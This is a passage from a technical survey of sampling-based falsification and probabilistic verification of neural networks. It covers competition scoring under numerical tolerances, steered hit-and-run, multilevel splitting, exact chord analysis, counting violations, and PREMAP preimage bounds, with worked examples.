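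SobolBox did much worse when Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition a second time with a tolerance of one millionth. They added the tolerance because they had noticed that rounding could make the same counterexample give different outputs on different hardware, so a violation that a tool had found might disappear when the judges checked it. SobolBox's accepted "holds" answers fell by 382, to 740, and its wrong results rose by the same number, to 437. If all 437 were false "holds" answers, 37% of its "holds" answers would be wrong.

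For these 382 instances, another tool's counterexample counted only with the tolerance, so whether SobolBox was wrong about them depends on how one treats violations of less than a millionth. The instances probably came mainly from SafeNLP, because the other benchmarks that SobolBox entered in 2025 contained only 139 known violations in their 2026 versions, too few to account for 437 errors. The tolerance affected tools that compute bounds much less. It raised the number of wrong results from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV, while α,β-CROWN had none in either case.

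In 2026, SobolBox was far more conservative. It had 204 accepted "holds" answers, none of them on SafeNLP, and only two wrong results, both on cGAN. The 300-point penalty for those two errors wiped out the 190 points it had earned from 19 correct answers on that benchmark.

In the cGAN results, the judges accepted nine "holds" answers from SobolBox, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved only eight properties. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. An unproved "holds" answer can therefore earn full points because no tool has found a counterexample, so a low number of penalties doesn't show that sampling can prove that a property holds.

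### Counterexamples near a wall

In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet the constraints exactly. The judges ran every submitted input in one fixed software environment on an ordinary processor. If the output was unsafe without any tolerance, the counterexample counted as correct, and any tool that had answered "holds" received the penalty. If the output was unsafe only within the tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earned full points, but tools that had answered "holds" received no penalty.

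The strict rule on inputs matters little for uniform samples, since few of them lie very close to a boundary. In the MNIST tests with a perturbation limit of 0.02, each pixel has a range 0.04 wide. Only about 0.4% of uniform points have at least one of their 784 pixels within 10⁻⁷ of either end of its range. That distance is roughly the precision of the 32-bit numbers that many networks use.

Gradient attacks are more likely to be affected by the rule, because clipping and projection put points exactly on the boundary of the box. For example, if an input may be at most 0.3, clipping can set it to the nearest 32-bit floating-point number, about 0.300000012, which is slightly too large. The attack should round such values towards the inside of the box.

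For a slanted wall, a program can move the point x a small fraction θ of the way towards the Chebyshev centre c. The slack of inequality i then becomes

(1 − θ) sᵢ(x) + θ sᵢ(c).

In the triangle, every slack at the centre is at least 0.29. If rounding has put a point outside by 10⁻⁷, moving it a millionth of the way towards the centre brings it back inside. The program must then rerun the network on the moved point, since the output may no longer be unsafe. If the only counterexamples lie on the wall, moving the point inward cannot work, and the program needs a point on the wall that the computer can represent exactly.

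Equality constraints are harder to satisfy, because they leave no interior to move the point into. Suppose ten proportions must add up to 1 and a program sets each to 0.1. This point fails the constraint whether the sum is rounded or exact. Adding the numbers one after another in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic gives 0.9999999999999999. Adding the stored numbers exactly gives slightly more than 1, because the computer stores 0.1 as a slightly larger number.

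In this case, the program can round the first nine proportions down to multiples of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, and set the last to 1 minus their sum. The computer can store these numbers exactly, so the equality holds without error. Equalities with coefficients such as 0.3 or 0.7 may have no solution that a computer can represent. It is then better to remove the equality from the query by adding a layer at the front of the network that computes x = x₀ + Nw. The input is now w, and the judges only have to check inequalities.

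## Steered sampling and estimates of rare violations

Uniform sampling ignores how close a safe point comes to violating the property. A sampler can use that information through a score s(x) that is positive exactly when the output is unsafe. The same kind of function guides a gradient attack. If several linear inequalities define the unsafe outputs, the score can be the smallest margin by which the output satisfies them, with a negative margin for any inequality that fails. For a classifier that should answer "7", Webb and colleagues use the highest output among the other classes minus the output for 7.

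### Hit-and-run guided by a score

The steered walk proposes a point x′ with an ordinary hit-and-run step, runs the network there, and moves with probability

min{1, exp(β(s(x′) − s(x)))}.

The acceptance rule always accepts a move to a higher score and sometimes accepts a move to a lower one. The larger the parameter β ≥ 0, the less often it accepts a given drop in score. Hit-and-run proposes x′ from x with the same density as x from x′, so this rule makes the long-run density of the walk proportional to exp(βs(x)). This density is uniform when β = 0.

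For the triangle, the score is s = x − y − 0.6, the neuron's value before the ReLU. The step worked out earlier goes from (0.2, 0.3) to (0.373, 0.530) and lowers the score from −0.700 to −0.758. With β = 10, the walk accepts this step 56% of the time. In the long run, the unsafe corner contains 8% of the points when β is 0, 60% when β is 5 and 91% when β is 10. However, when β is high, the walk has trouble leaving a local maximum of the score that is still safe.

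The share of unsafe points no longer estimates the violation fraction p. Weighting each point by exp(−βs(x)) corrects for the steering in principle, but when β is large, a few low-scoring points carry nearly all the weight.

### Where the method comes from

*Sampling of Shape Expressions* (Basset, Dang and colleagues, 2021) traces the use of hit-and-run in falsification to a 2010 conference paper by Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, *Monte-Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems*. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete switching, like a car with an automatic gearbox. *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, 2011) gives a fuller account. Its score, called robustness, measures how far a simulated run is from breaking a requirement and has the opposite sign to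 s. The method adjusts β during the search so that the walk accepts about half of its proposals.

The experiments compared the steered walk with uniform sampling on a gearbox model and on an electronic signal converter. Each method had 100 runs of at most 1,000 simulations. The table shows how many runs found a violation.

| System and requirement | Steered walk | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
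| Gearbox, requirement 1 | 97 | 100 |
| Gearbox, requirement 2 | 96 | 100 |
| Gearbox, requirement 3 | 51 | 0 |
| Gearbox, requirements 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Converter, input within ±0.45 | 84 | 81 |
| Converter, input within ±0.40 | 58 | 40 |
| Converter, input within ±0.35 | 21 | 1 |

On requirement 3, uniform sampling found no violation in 100,000 samples, so the probability p of a violation is below about 0.00003 with 95% confidence. The steered walk needed at most about 2,000 simulations per violation. On the two easy requirements, it did slightly worse than uniform sampling, which Abbas and colleagues attribute to walks that got trapped at local optima and were not restarted. They recommend random sampling early in a design, while errors are common, and the steered walk later.

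The test by Basset and colleagues is weaker evidence for steering. They searched for pilot commands that make an aircraft's elevator control miss its target, and required the commands to follow a realistic pattern with thin, nonlinear constraints. A particle swarm that rejected invalid commands found nothing in 102 simulations and 353 seconds. A search with hit-and-run proposals, run only once, succeeded after 10 iterations and 32 seconds. But this search used the score only to record the best command so far, so the gain probably came from staying inside the constraints.

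The cross-entropy method is an alternative to hit-and-run for steering samples. It repeatedly fits a distribution to the best inputs and samples from it. *Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems* reports that it found violations faster and more consistently than the competing methods in the same software. Webb and colleagues consider it unsuitable for networks with many inputs because it relies on importance sampling, which scales poorly with dimension.

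None of these systems was a neural network, and the simulators did not provide derivatives. When a network's derivatives are available and informative, a gradient attack is usually a more direct way to search for violations.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting uses the score to estimate p as well as to find violations. Kahn and Harris described it in 1951 for particles passing through a barrier. It replaces one rare event with a series of common ones:

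1. Draw N uniform points from the polytope and compute their scores.
2. Set a threshold L₁ that a tenth of the points reach.
3. Discard the points below L₁, and copy survivors at random until there are N points again.
4. Move every copy by M steps of a random walk that refuses any move to a score below L₁. This separates the copies and spreads them over the region that remains.
5. Set a higher threshold L₂ that a tenth of the new points reach, and continue in the same way.
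6. When at least a tenth of the points are unsafe, record their share and stop.

The estimate of p is the product of the recorded shares. By the rule for conditional probabilities, the share of the polytope with a score above L₂ is the share above L₁ times the share of those points that are also above L₂.

As an example, change the threshold in the triangle's network so that only points with x − y > 0.99859 are counterexamples. By the formula (1 − c)²/2, p is then one in a million. With exact sampling, the stages would be:

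| Stage | Remaining points have x − y above | Share of previous region | Share of triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.553 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 0.859 | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
| 3 | 0.9553 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 0.9859 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 0.99553 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 0.99859 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ |

The program sets these thresholds as it runs. With N = 10,000, each threshold is the score of the 1,000th best point. The program uses only the ranking of the points, so replacing the score with its cube, for instance, would change nothing. The steered walk, however, depends on the scale of the score.

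If the refreshed points were independent, each stage would add 0.9/(0.1 × 10,000) = 0.0009 to the relative variance of the product. Six stages would add 0.0054, which gives a relative standard error of about 7%. Plain sampling needs 185 million network evaluations for the same accuracy. Splitting needs five refreshes of 10,000 × M steps, which is 50 million evaluations for M = 1,000, or less than four times fewer than plain sampling. For p = 10⁻¹², however, splitting needs about 110 million evaluations, while plain sampling needs nearly 10¹⁴ for the same accuracy.

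A tester who only wants one counterexample has less reason to use splitting at p = 10⁻⁶. A sample of three million uniform points contains one with 95% probability, and testing them takes far fewer evaluations than the 50 million needed for splitting. Splitting is better when p is much smaller or when a shorter walk is enough to refresh the points.

### Refreshing the points with hit-and-run

The region where the score exceeds a threshold is usually curved or nonconvex, so the points where a chord crosses its boundary are unknown. Hit-and-run can draw a point on a chord of the polytope, run the network, and draw again on the same chord if the score is too low. When a thousandth of the chord lies in the region, this takes 1,000 draws on average.

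Basset and colleagues reduce the number of failed draws by shrinking the chord. After each failure, the program cuts the chord at the failed point, keeps the part that contains the current position, and draws from that. If the valid part is a thousandth of the chord and lies at one end, the average number of draws falls from 1,000 to 1 + ln(1,000), or about 8. When the region is convex, the accepted point is still exactly uniform on the valid part. In their tests on a three-dimensional shell between radii 0.99 and 1, more than a tenth of the draws succeeded with shrinking.

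### The experiments of Webb and colleagues

Webb and colleagues adapted splitting to neural networks in 2018. They refreshed points with a simple local random walk instead of hit-and-run, and suggested gradient-based walks as an improvement. When a property holds, p = 0 and the stages would never end, so they made the program stop and return zero if the running product falls below a chosen limit.

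The smallest network tested takes six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. It came with 500 properties, of which 172 have counterexamples. With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, splitting found a counterexample for all 172 and returned zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion points missed the eight rarest. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and about 3 minutes with plain sampling.

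They also tested changes to single images on larger networks:

| Data and network | Points N | Splitting | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, two hidden layers of 256 | 10,000 | a few minutes | 5 billion points, about 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet with 2 million parameters | 300 | 5 to 15 minutes | 5 million points, about an hour |

The two methods agreed where violations were common enough for plain sampling to measure p. For rarer violations, there was no independent check, and the only supporting evidence was that the estimates stabilized as M increased. On MNIST, 250 steps per refresh gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many inputs, needed more steps.

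In another experiment, they tracked p while training a network to resist small changes to its inputs. They set the limit at e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, far below anything plain sampling could reach. Training against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel also helped against changes of 0.2, but robustness to changes of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data.

The estimate of p has no certified error margin. Webb and colleagues cite a proof that the estimate is correct on average if every refresh samples perfectly and no single score value has positive probability. However, a finite walk samples only approximately, and some networks violate the second condition.

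Other groups have since published sampling-based robustness checks with statistical guarantees. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites three from 2021, by Baluta and colleagues, Tit and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues.

### Separate pieces and flat scores

Raising the threshold can break the remaining region into separate pieces. Suppose the score has a broad hill whose top is safe and a small hill whose top is unsafe. At the first threshold the two are already separate, and the small hill covers one ten-thousandth of the polytope. The chance that no initial point lands on the small hill is 37% with 10,000 points and 97% with 300, the number used in the DenseNet test. If none does, a local walk can't cross the gap later, so all the points climb the broad hill and the program eventually returns zero.

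The few runs that start with a point on the small hill overestimate p. If the thresholds are fixed in advance, these overestimates exactly balance the underestimates from the other runs over many runs, but someone who has done only five runs and got an estimate of zero each time can't tell this from the results.

Hit-and-run can sometimes cross the gap between two hills, since one chord may pass through both. Shrinking the chord makes this less likely, because a failed draw between the hills cuts off the far one. Chords that connect two small regions are also rare when the network has many inputs.

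The method can't rank points that all have the same score. Suppose a network's output is constant over the safe region, so that every safe point scores −0.1. The threshold becomes −0.1, the method keeps every point, and the stage contributes a factor of 1. The walk then searches uniformly until it finds a counterexample by chance. The running product never falls, so the stopping rule never triggers, and the program also needs a limit on the number of stages.

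In the triangle, scoring by the value before the ReLU avoids the problem. But a deeper network can be flat because all neurons in some hidden layer are inactive. In that case no output score can recover the missing information, so the program would have to use the values entering those neurons.

### Exact analysis along a chord

For a ReLU network, testing single points on a chord is unnecessary. Along any straight line, the network's output consists of finitely many straight pieces, so a program can compute every violation on the chord. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, give an algorithm, ExactLine, that works through the network layer by layer:

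1. Start with the two ends of the chord as the only breakpoints.
2. Compute the input to every neuron in the next layer at each breakpoint. Between neighbouring breakpoints, these values change linearly.
3. If a neuron's input goes from u at one breakpoint to v at the next and the signs differ, add a breakpoint at the fraction −u/(v − u) of the way, where the neuron switches on or off.
4. Apply the ReLU and repeat for the next layer.

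At the end, the output is linear between breakpoints, so an unsafe set defined by linear inequalities intersects each piece in at most one interval.

In the original triangle example, the chord from (0, 0.4) to (0.8, 0) passes through (0.2, 0.3). The neuron's input is −1 at the first end and 0.2 at the second, so the neuron switches five sixths of the way along, at (0.667, 0.067). The last sixth of the chord is unsafe, so a uniform draw on the chord finds a violation one time in six, while exact analysis always finds one. On a random line through (0.2, 0.3), exact analysis finds a violation about 15% of the time, compared with about 2% for an ordinary step.

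With l layers of d neurons, the number of pieces is at most of order dˡ. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the number stays manageable in practice because most neurons don't switch along a given line. Their program often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons. Each breakpoint requires roughly one network evaluation, so a chord with 100 breakpoints takes about as long as testing 100 points.

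They applied the method to an ACAS Xu network by varying the distance of an approaching aircraft. Within a stretch where the network advised "weak left", they found an interval of "strong left" that the sampled plot had missed. They suggest searching for counterexamples this way before running a complete verifier, but leave it as future work.

No published tool appears to combine exact chord analysis with hit-and-run, although one could easily have gone unnoticed. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) comes close. Its method takes two points where a network's output has opposite signs and repeatedly halves the segment between them to locate the boundary. Twenty halvings locate a crossing to within a millionth of the segment's length, but the method needs an unsafe point to start with. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (2023)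 uses hit-and-run on ReLU networks to count the faces of the regions where the network is linear.

The combination could also help estimate p. A hit-and-run step leaves the uniform distribution unchanged, so the average unsafe share of the chords equals p, and these shares vary less than the yes-or-no results of single points. In multilevel splitting, exact analysis would identify which parts of a chord lie above the threshold. The walk could then draw from all of them without rejection, including parts separated from the current point by a stretch below the threshold.

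A random chord is still a poor way to search in high dimensions. In the earlier example with 784 inputs, the output is unsafe when the inputs sum to more than 392. The largest sum on a random chord through the centre of the cube is usually below 20, so even checking every point on the chord will usually find no violation.

### Counting the unsafe inputs

The methods so far estimate p. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* computes it exactly by the repeated halving described earlier, and proves that the task is #P-complete, or as hard as counting all solutions of a logic formula. On three networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the exact count took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five or ten inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours. A newer verifier than the one used, which dates from 2018, might be faster, but the number of pieces would still grow quickly with the number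 of inputs.

For larger problems, the paper proposes an approximate method, CountingProVe. Each round works as follows:

1. Sample some violations, and split the box at their median along one input.
2. Keep one half at random and discard the other.
3. After s splits, when the remaining box is small enough, count its violations exactly.
4. Multiply the violating volume by 2ˢ, divide by the volume of the original box, and reduce the result by a factor of 2^β, where β is now a safety margin.

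Every violation survives each split with probability 1/2, wherever the cut falls. The volume in step 4 is therefore correct on average before the reduction, and averages 2^(−β) times the true value after it. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative number can exceed its average by a given factor, one round overestimates p with probability at most 2^(−β). The program takes the smallest result of t independent rounds as its lower limit on p. This limit is too high only if every round overestimates, which has probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, that is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. This guarantee holds for any choice of splits, though a poor choice makes the limit looser. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit.

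The paper gives the resulting interval a confidence of at least 99%. Since either limit can fail, the argument strictly guarantees 98.4%.

| Network | Exact p | Exact count | CountingProVe interval | CountingProVe time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | 20.78% | 234 min | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 min |
| Five inputs | not finished | 24 h limit | 8.42% to 13.2% | 122 min |
| Ten inputs | not finished | 24 h limit | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 min |
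| ACAS Xu 2.7, five inputs | not finished | 24 h limit | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 min |

Plain sampling does much better on these examples. The input sets are boxes, which are easy to sample uniformly, and by Hoeffding's inequality a million independent points estimate p to within 0.16 percentage points with 99% confidence. At the speed assumed earlier for a control network, a graphics processor evaluates that many points in about 0.03 seconds. CountingProVe took four hours on the ACAS Xu network to produce a wider interval with the same kind of guarantee. The exact count gives p with no chance of error, which sampling can't do, but it works only for very small problems.

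### Enclosing the unsafe inputs in polytopes

PREMAP bounds p above and below without counting. It computes inner polytopes, which contain only inputs whose outputs lie in a chosen set, and outer polytopes, which together contain all such inputs. If the chosen set is the unsafe set, the inner polytopes' share of the volume is at most p and the outer polytopes' share is at least p.

The polytopes come from linear bounds on the network. In the triangle, suppose the property forbids outputs above 0.1, which makes p = 4.5%. The neuron's input h = x − y − 0.6 lies between −1.6 and 0.4. Over that range, ReLU(h) is at least h and at most 0.2h + 0.32, the straight line through the two ends of its graph. The lower bound shows that every point with h > 0.1 is unsafe, and these points fill 4.5% of the triangle. The upper bound shows that a point is safe only when 0.2h + 0.32 ≤ 0.1, which means x − y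 ≤ −0.5. The remaining points form the outer polytope, which fills 87.5% of the triangle. Splitting the triangle where h = 0 makes both bounds exact, so both give p = 4.5%.

PREMAP repeats such splits on inputs or neurons and adjusts the linear bounds to bring the two volumes closer together. It uses sampled points to decide where to split, but the proof that a polytope is an inner or outer approximation doesn't depend on them. An earlier version, *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), computed only inner polytopes. Zhang and colleagues report reaching the same precision in half the time with their new rule for choosing which input to split.

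The preprint *PREMAP* (2024) compares its method with two others on a network that assigns a position, given by two coordinates, to one of four parking places. An exact method took more than 50 minutes for each place, while PREMAP took 1.0 to 1.3 seconds. PREMAP's inner polytopes covered 92% to 96% of the true region, and its outer ones were 6% to 10% too large. Invprop, an existing method, computed tighter outer polytopes in slightly less time but was slower and less precise for the inner ones.

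PREMAP takes a box as its input set. For a polytope P, one can add P's inequalities Ax ≤ b to each polytope PREMAP returns, and the inner and outer guarantees still hold within P. Bounding p then requires the volumes of all the resulting polytopes. In high dimensions, a program would have to estimate these volumes by sampling, so the bound on p would hold only with some confidence. Every point drawn from an inner polytope would still be a counterexample.

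Outer polytopes also make sampling more efficient. If they fill a share r of P and a share q of uniform points in them are unsafe, then the unsafe share of P is p = rq. In the earlier triangle example with limits x > 0.6 and y < 0.2, r is 0.12 and q is two thirds, so p is 0.08. The sampler only has to estimate q, which is much larger than p when the enclosure is tight. Mangal and colleagues proposed this combination in 2019, enclosing the region that may violate the property and then using importance sampling to estimate how much of it does.

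*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) estimates bounds from samples. It uses the most extreme sampled values to estimate how far beyond them the true extreme lies. The resulting bounds can be tighter than proved ones, but they hold only with some probability and under an assumption about how values are distributed near the extreme. ReLU networks meet this assumption only after the method has fixed their neurons as active or inactive, which adds linear constraints. The method handles these constraints by rejection sampling, which can discard nearly all points when there are many constraints. Hit-and-run would avoid that loss, but its points are dependent, and the method's argument requires independent ones.
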